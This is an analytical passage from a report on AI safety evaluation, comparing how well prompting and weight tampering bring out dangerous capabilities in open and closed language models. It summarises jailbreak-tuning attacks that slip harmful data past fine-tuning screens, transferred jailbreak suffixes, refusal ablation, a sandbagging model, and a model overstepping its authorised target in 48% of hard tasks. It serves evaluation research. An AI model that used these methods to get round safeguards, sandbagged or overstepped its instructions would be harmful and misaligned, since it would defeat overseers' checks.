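No outside group repeated the training before release. OpenAI later said it had asked outside assessors to review its methods and results because the fine-tuning took so many resources. One of them, METR (2025), worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft.

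METR's main criticism concerns the threshold for High capability in biology, which gpt-oss was supposed to stay below. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Readers therefore have to rely on the comparison with o3. METR notes that o3 was close to High and had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests. If gpt-oss is somewhat less capable than o3, its margin below the threshold is still unknown and possibly small. The comparison also works only if OpenAI assessed o3 correctly.

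The review improved the study. METR asked for training data that resembled the protocol-debugging test, and OpenAI added the protocols with inserted errors. METR also asked OpenAI to report which failures were due to refusals and which to a lack of ability, and the final paper gives separate results for the anti-refusal model. OpenAI counts nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight.

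OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether to release gpt-oss, or what an actor with more resources than the assumed attacker could do. For example, a biology company might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and then publish the new weights, giving others a more capable starting point.

### Government tests of 2026 releases

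Two government assessments from the summer of 2026 used much lighter elicitation on open-weight models. Both concern cybersecurity, and neither describes any fine-tuning.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that were meant mainly to measure how far they trail closed models. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 separate hacking tasks, with difficulty ranging from technically minded novice to expert. It also ran the models as agents in "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

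Refusals were hardly an obstacle. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and the testers tried again. UK AISI says it did not pursue "specific elicitation or optimisations" and that its results probably underestimate the models slightly.

The gpt-oss result gives some support for "slightly", since fine-tuning barely improved that model's hacking either. But the result may not apply to newer models. Because gpt-oss never completed a simulated network without hints, it may have had too few successes to learn from. GLM-5.2 reached about step 11 of "The Last Ones", which gives an attacker more to reinforce, so fine-tuning might improve it more than it improved gpt-oss, though the institute's tests cannot show whether it would.

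The second assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI carried it out with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The assessment first appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before the company was due to publish the weights. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

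| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (score) | 24% | 32% | not listed here |
| "The Last Ones" (average step reached, of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

On ExploitBench, the leading US models gained full control of the target program on an average of 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none. The institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards for the comparison. They did not need to do anything similar for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

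Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, but it completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The complete run matters more here than the average because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. The testers obtained that run without changing the weights.

### Prompt scores and tampering scores for the same model

The table shows how each study tried prompting and tampering.

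| Study | Prompting | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| *TamperBench* | Plain requests | Nine attacks, 40 search trials each |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Plain requests | Fine-tuning and refusal ablation |
| Wallace and colleagues, biology | Plain requests to the released model | Reinforcement learning with a browser |
| Wallace and colleagues, cybersecurity | Agent runs, with no refusals | Reinforcement learning and training on successful attempts |
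| UK AISI | Agent runs with repeated attempts | None described |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Agent runs with repeated attempts | None described |

Only the gpt-oss cybersecurity tests come close to a serious attempt at both black-box and white-box elicitation, and the gap there was small. For refusals, the nearest equivalent is Kuo and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without an added safeguard, where the difference between abliteration and prefilling was 65 points. That figure probably overstates the gap, because their prefilling attack was weak.

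These studies answer some questions that the controlled experiments could not. Tampering removes ordinary refusal training from models with 70 and even 405 billion parameters, so the weakness is not limited to small laboratory models. The gpt-oss study also tested a much more determined attacker than any experiment on unlearned models did. It found that extra training added little to hacking skills that the developer had already trained extensively, which no experiment on a deliberately weakened model could have shown.

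These measurements cannot establish whether a released model has a hidden ability. None of the studies in the table reports running its fine-tuning on a password-locked model as a control, so where fine-tuning added little, it may have been too weak to reveal such an ability.

The missing prompt scores would be easier to obtain. TamperBench's models are public and its software is open, so researchers could run PAIR, prefilling and multi-turn attacks on the untampered models and grade the replies in the same way. A larger omission is that the two government tests discussed here did not measure dangerous biology in the 2026 models. They cover only cybersecurity, where refusals were rarely an obstacle and prompting may miss little. In biology, gpt-oss went from refusing every threat-creation question to beating the expert baseline, so a test that relied on plain requests could miss a great deal.

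## What the results say about closed models

Most measurements so far come from open-weight models, but many of the most capable models are closed. Evaluators can apply open-model results to closed models in three ways, and each needs different evidence.

| Inference | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The method works | Fine-tuning removes refusals from Llama, so it will remove them from GPT-4.1 | A successful attack on the closed model |
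| The gap is similar | Prompts missed 38 points on an open model, so they miss about 38 on a closed one | Prompt and tampering scores for the same closed model, repeated on several models |
| The bound holds | A developer gets little from its closed model by fine-tuning it, so outsiders will get little with prompts | Comparable models that resisted fine-tuning and then faced a serious attempt with prompts |

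The developer fine-tunes its own model, so the bound does not depend on the gap being the same size in open and closed models. Open models matter here only as evidence that tampering scores are usually at least as high as prompt scores.

### Fine-tuning through a commercial interface

There is good evidence that fine-tuning attacks work on closed models. In 2023, researchers jailbroke GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on only ten examples through OpenAI's interface. Providers have since added checks. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual one, in which the provider runs a classifier over the uploaded training data and rejects the dataset if too much of it looks harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that OpenAI also logged a safety evaluation of the job when GPT-4o-mini was trained on harmless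 data.

These checks have not stopped the attacks. *Jailbreak-Tuning* tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic allowed customers to fine-tune in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers hid harmful examples among many harmless ones to get past the screening. The most effective version of the attack brought the models close to the maximum StrongREJECT score. A training job cost about $50 on average. Three of the four OpenAI models tested on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scored about as well as they had before the attack.

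Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, trained 13 open models and three closed ones on answers to ordinary questions, altered to disrupt the models' tendency to refuse. The training data contained no harmful examples. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, the share of safe replies fell by 45 percentage points for the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 53 points for the open Llama-3.1-8B and gpt-oss-20B and 37 points for the open Qwen2.5-32B.

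The closed model's result is within the range of the open ones, but the attacks differed. Guo and colleagues trained all the weights of the open models on 1,000 examples. Providers of closed models do not allow that, so Guo and colleagues trained those models on the full set of about 52,000 examples, using whatever method each provider applies. In their preliminary tests, LoRA was too weak to change refusals in some open models. If the providers use something similar, a developer with the weights could probably achieve more than an outside customer.

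Screening also weakens the attacks that outsiders can run. Google's Vertex AI platform did not screen training data, so *Jailbreak-Tuning* could compare its diluted attack with one that used only harmful examples. The undiluted attack raised harmfulness scores by around 50 percentage points more on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and by 10 to 20 more on Gemini 2.0 Flash. An evaluator who could only run the diluted attack would have badly underestimated how far fine-tuning could change Gemini 1.5 Flash.

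Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning through these interfaces can add a lot to a closed model's performance, even where nobody has suppressed an ability. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* mentions that fine-tuning GPT-4o on expert demonstrations led to what was then a record score on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering. The demonstrations could have taught the model something new, though, so it is unclear from the score how much of the gain came from abilities it already had.

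Outsiders are losing fine-tuning access to closed models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start after 7 May 2026. From 2 July, OpenAI also excluded customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers can start new training jobs only until 6 January 2027. OpenAI scheduled the removal of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 nano for 23 October 2026, which prevents outsiders from repeating some of the experiments above. Microsoft still lets its current customers train GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), but both models are old. Future measurements on the strongest closed models will probably have to come from the developers or from assessors they invite.

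### Prompts optimised on open models

Prompts transfer to closed models less reliably than fine-tuning does. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested a fixed set of jailbreaks on 380 pairs of open models. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models. It varied between less similar models, though strong jailbreaks sometimes worked on both. The paper attributes transfer to shared internal representations. Outsiders cannot inspect these in a closed model, so they cannot easily tell in advance whether a prompt will transfer.

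Results on closed models vary widely. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimised one suffix on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The suffix succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. In *Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (2025), the choice of open model mattered as much as the choice of target. The table shows success rates for prompts from one method, AdvPrompter, using the higher of the two rates the paper reports.

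| Open model used to build the prompts | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 33% | 2% | 87% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% | 14% | 24% |

An evaluator who used only Llama 2 would have concluded that GPT-4o was very vulnerable and GPT-3.5 Turbo much less so. With Llama 3, the order is reversed. The paper's own method did better, succeeding on 52% to 92% of requests when built on Llama 3 8B. But it started from templates taken from another published attack, so some of its success may come from the templates rather than the optimisation.

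Newer closed models seem less vulnerable to prompts optimised on open models. *JailBound* (2026) optimised prompts on Qwen2.5-14B and tested them on other models. Among the open models, the prompts succeeded on average 24% of the time on Llama-3.2-11B and 57% on Qwen2.5-32B, and even more often on some other families. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had the lowest success rates, and Google's were in between.

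The usual explanation for failed transfer is overfitting. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that optimised strings depend on the weights of the model used to build them. On another model, the strings no longer draw attention away from the harmful words in the request, so the model refuses. *JailBound* also suggests that its most heavily optimised prompts may transfer worse for this reason.

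Attacks can fail to transfer even between models in the same family. Guo and colleagues optimised a GCG suffix directly on Gemma-2-2B, which cut the share of safe replies to AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, from 100% to 51%. On Gemma-2-27B, a suffix optimised on another Gemma model cut the share only from 99.8% to 95%. The larger model may also be harder to attack directly, but the same pattern appeared in the Llama and Qwen families.

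A transferred prompt that works proves that the closed model is vulnerable, but one that fails proves very little. An evaluator testing a closed model can use GCG and AutoPrompt only by transferring prompts from open models, and so will probably miss more vulnerabilities than the access gap measured on open models suggests.

A fine-tuning interface can make up some of this difference. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Fun-tuning, an attack that uses the training loss the interface reports as feedback to improve a prompt. The result is still an input-space attack, although an ordinary user could not have built it.

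### The nearest measurements of the gap

*Jailbreak-Tuning* comes closest to measuring the access gap on closed models because it also tested six strong jailbreaks without fine-tuning. Under all six, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored below 0.6 on StrongREJECT and the other models scored below 0.5. The best fine-tuning attacks reached 0.8 or more, so the gap between these attacks and the jailbreaks was more than 0.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and more than 0.3 for the other models.

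These results are good evidence that closed models can have a substantial gap in refusals, but its exact size is less certain. The search covered only six jailbreaks, and a better prompt would shrink the gap. A stronger fine-tuning attack could widen it, but only a little, because the fine-tuning scores are already above 0.8.

The plain fine-tuning attack did much worse than the best one. On GPT-4o, training on diluted harmful data without a jailbreak gave a score of about 0.35. Adding a harmless-looking style instruction to the training examples and test prompts raised the score to at least 0.7. The published results give only an upper limit of 0.5 for prompts, so it is unclear whether the plain attack beat the best prompt on GPT-4o. A developer that ran only the plain attack could not safely have treated its score as a ceiling.

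*Jailbreak-Tuning* also found that jailbreaks that work better as prompts tend to work better when combined with fine-tuning. This is not good evidence that tampering results predict prompt success, because the correlation is across different jailbreaks on the same model. It does not show that the models most vulnerable to fine-tuning are also the most vulnerable to prompts. The comparison also included few jailbreaks, and most of them had little effect without fine-tuning.

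The gap for one model is only a rough guide to the gap for another, as Guo and colleagues' results for open models show. They ran five hand-written jailbreaks, GCG and two kinds of fine-tuning on each of six models. The table gives the access gap for each model and benchmark, calculated from their scores. The gap is the rate of unsafe replies under the better fine-tuning method minus the rate under the best prompt.

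| Model | AdvBench | Sorry-Bench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 12 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47 | 18 | 38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52 | 29 | 38 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33 | 10 | 36 |
| Qwen2-7B | 38 | −9 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 31 | 23 | 26 |

Nobody can predict a closed model's gap to within ten or twenty points from a single open model, because open models differ too much from each other under the same attacks. On AdvBench alone, their gaps range from 17 to 52 points. The gap varies just as much between benchmarks, and on Sorry-Bench it is negative for Qwen2-7B because a jailbreak that forbids typical refusal phrases beat both kinds of fine-tuning.

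Developers could measure the gap on refusals more directly by comparing the model they release with a "helpful-only" version. Some already have both. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 says the company tested several snapshots with broad safety training, several helpful-only snapshots and the final release candidate. A developer could run the same jailbreaks on the final model and subtract its best score from the helpful-only version's score. The difference would be close to the access gap for refusals, but it could still be too small, because a helpful-only model may have abilities that only further training would bring out.

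Some comparisons made with safeguards removed don't measure this gap. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time on difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures compare two different models, and they measure how often each oversteps its instructions rather than how much an evaluator can elicit from it. To estimate the gap, OpenAI would need to test one model on one task with the same prompts, with and without its safeguards, and then fine-tune it.

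### Casper's safety case

None of these measurements is needed for the safety case that Casper proposed in April 2025, in which a developer relies on its closed model's resistance to fine-tuning on a few examples. The argument has three steps:

1. If a model has a harmful capability, fine-tuning on a few examples brings it out at least as well as any other method, even if it is hidden behind an unknown trigger.
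2. Fine-tuning on a few examples does not bring out the capability in this model.
3. Therefore prompts will not bring it out either, and prompts are all that outsiders can use.

For open-weight models, Casper claimed only that the same resistance could show a model is probably no worse than the alternatives already available. The weaker claim makes sense because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model for much longer than the testers did.

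The proposal is attractive because it replaces an endless search with a test a developer can finish. Che and colleagues justify testing beyond what attackers can do by analogy with engineering, where a building must withstand several times the load it will carry in use. If the model withstands an attack outsiders cannot run, the developer has a margin of safety.

The most immediate problem is that models with harmful capabilities have so far failed the test in step 2. Casper said so in the same talk, citing ten papers on how easily fine-tuning breaks safeguards. Seven months later, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), he put the limit of current techniques at "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" fine-tuning steps. The proposal is therefore best seen as a research goal. A developer whose model fails the test learns that the model has the capability, but not whether outsiders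 can reach it with prompts, and has to rely on other safeguards.

Step 1 is the weaker premise, since the bound sometimes failed against the UK AI Security Institute's attack and against Cascade. Qwen2-7B is another exception. It would help if developers required the fine-tuning score to be well below a dangerous level, and a defender of the argument could add that exceptions are fairly rare. But a handful of exceptions gives little idea of how large the margin should be, particularly for models that resist fine-tuning, on which there is little evidence.

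The engineering analogy has a related weakness. A building that can hold ten times the expected weight may still not survive a fire, because fire damages it in a different way. Che and colleagues acknowledge that prompts and tampering may work through different mechanisms, so a safeguard such as SEAM, which was built against fine-tuning, may not work against prompts.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data would easily pass a test based on a few examples, yet they could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. A closed model with a search tool could therefore pass Casper's test and still help a user apply what it finds. The test would still be right about what the model knew, but a safety case has to cover the whole product, including search.

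Fine-tuning also has to target the right ability, as the tests on the sandbagger Oak showed. A hidden capability would matter most on tasks no expert has done, and a developer may have no correct examples of those to train on.

Even a well-designed test gives only empirical evidence. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that current optimisation methods may miss some of a model's weaknesses, so resistance to white-box attacks sets an upper limit on its true robustness. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

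The test is still useful despite these objections. A developer could combine it with prompts, search tools and attacks on the model's activations, and use resistance to fine-tuning as one part of a larger safety case. Researchers could also test the argument more directly by taking models that resist fine-tuning but still write fluently, such as O'Brien's filtered models, and offering prizes for prompts that extract the missing knowledge without supplying it. If skilled attackers failed for months on several such models, step 1 would be much more credible for models of this kind.

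### Model size and training

Che and colleagues worked only with versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while leading closed models are probably far larger. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the gap on refusals may be smaller in larger models. This is not obvious from the table, because they optimised GCG directly on some models and transferred it to others. If the comparison includes only the hand-written jailbreaks, the gap on AdvBench is smaller for the larger model in all three families:

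| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 58 | 47 |
| Llama | 53 | 33 |
| Qwen | 50 | 31 |

The same is true in five of the six comparisons on the other two benchmarks. Fine-tuning was usually less effective on the larger model, perhaps because 1,000 examples were too few for it. There are only three pairs, and the Qwen models are from different generations, so something other than size could easily explain the trend.

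Size may have the opposite effect for dangerous knowledge, because Dombrowski and colleagues found that the safety gap widened with model size. However, the safety gap is only an upper limit on the access gap. Overall, we cannot infer the direction of the error from model size.

A model's maximum prompt length has a more predictable effect. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) studied attacks that fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, but its tests on a small Llama model were limited to 8,192 tokens. Leading models accept much longer prompts. The many-example attack that failed on Che and colleagues' models might have succeeded on a model that learns better from examples. The gap measured on open models is then too large, because the prompts tested on them are weaker than those available against a closed model.

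### Long reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but most of the models in the controlled experiments did not. Fine-tuning can still remove refusals from reasoning models. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, gpt-oss-20B gave safe replies to 99.6% of AdvBench requests before training and 43% afterwards.

For abilities that nobody has suppressed, reasoning probably makes the gap measured on open models an overestimate of the gap on closed models. A reasoning model can already work through the problem from a plain prompt, so a few training examples add less. They may even make the model worse, because demonstrations from one model can disrupt another's reasoning. After Guo and colleagues' training, gpt-oss lost a substantial part of its skill at writing database queries.

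Longer reasoning could widen or narrow the gap for refusals. It gives a model more opportunity to recognise a disguised request and refuse it, which would make prompts less effective and widen the gap. But it also gives an attacker more text to influence, which could narrow the gap. Researchers could measure the effect by running the same jailbreaks and fine-tuning on an open-weight reasoning model with its reasoning on and off.

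### Filters around the model

Closed products often include classifiers that block harmful requests or replies. An outsider has to get every prompt past these classifiers, but a developer who fine-tunes the weights directly does not. The classifiers therefore lower the prompt score without changing the tampering score. Open-model experiments rarely include such filters, so they underestimate the gap for the deployed product.

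A closed model's filters support the bound, because if fine-tuning would have beaten prompts without the filters, it will beat them by more with the filters on. The extra difference comes from the filters, not the model, and it disappears if an attacker gets around the filters or someone steals the weights. An evaluator who wants to compare open and closed models should test the closed one with its filters off.

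When an outsider uses a fine-tuning interface, the provider also screens the training data. This can lower both scores, so the measured gap may be larger or smaller than the one the developer would find.

### Agent tools

Closed models often work as agents that can search the web, run code and correct their own mistakes. On tests of knowledge, the gap measured on open models therefore overestimates the gap for closed ones. If fine-tuning restores facts that a search would find, an evaluator with prompts and a search tool can reach much the same score.

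The direction is unknown for longer tasks. OpenAI's threshold for Critical capability in cybersecurity includes planning and carrying out new attacks on well-defended targets when given a high-level goal. A gap measured on multiple-choice questions or single harmful replies is very weak evidence about such a task. The small gain from fine-tuning gpt-oss on hacking also may not apply to a model that already completes some long attacks.

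Findings about how agents behave can still carry over to closed models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) studied how open models decide whether to use a tool when a request is harmful, then repeated the behavioural part of the study on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Of the three components it varied, the same one had the largest effect on all three closed models. That effect ranged from 23 to 51 percentage points, so the consistent pattern still gave a poor estimate of its size in any particular model.

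### Undisclosed training methods

Developers of closed models seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to choose a comparable open model, and the choice can completely change the estimated gap. Fine-tuning recovers much from a model whose developer used ordinary unlearning, but little from one that never saw the material. Estimates from unlearned models are therefore too high for a closed model whose developer filtered its training data, and too low for one whose developer suppressed dangerous knowledge more thoroughly than the open model's developer did.

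A developer knows which of these applies and can choose a suitable comparison, but an outsider has to treat the direction as unknown. Assessors could narrow the range without learning any trade secrets by asking whether the developer filtered the relevant data, trained the model to refuse, or tried to make it unlearn anything.

### The lag of open models

Estimates put open models a few months to a year behind closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues cited a lag of six to twelve months in 2025, and that November Casper described open models as "a few months behind". Epoch AI, a research organisation, put the lag at about four months in May 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months for cyber tasks in July.

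A short lag between closed and open models means researchers could soon run both black-box and white-box tests on an open model about as capable as today's closed ones. But most of the studies discussed here use models that are much further behind the closed ones than the best open models are. The largest set of controlled experiments uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024.

Open models lag behind closed ones, so the gaps measured on them are too low for abilities that have only just appeared in closed models. A model that lacks an ability scores near zero both with prompts and after a short round of fine-tuning, so its measured gap is also near zero. gpt-oss's 0% in the simulated networks is therefore not evidence that prompts reveal everything a model can do, because gpt-oss lacked the ability being tested. A closed model that can complete some of these attacks might have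 a large gap, but researchers could not measure it on an open model until one caught up.
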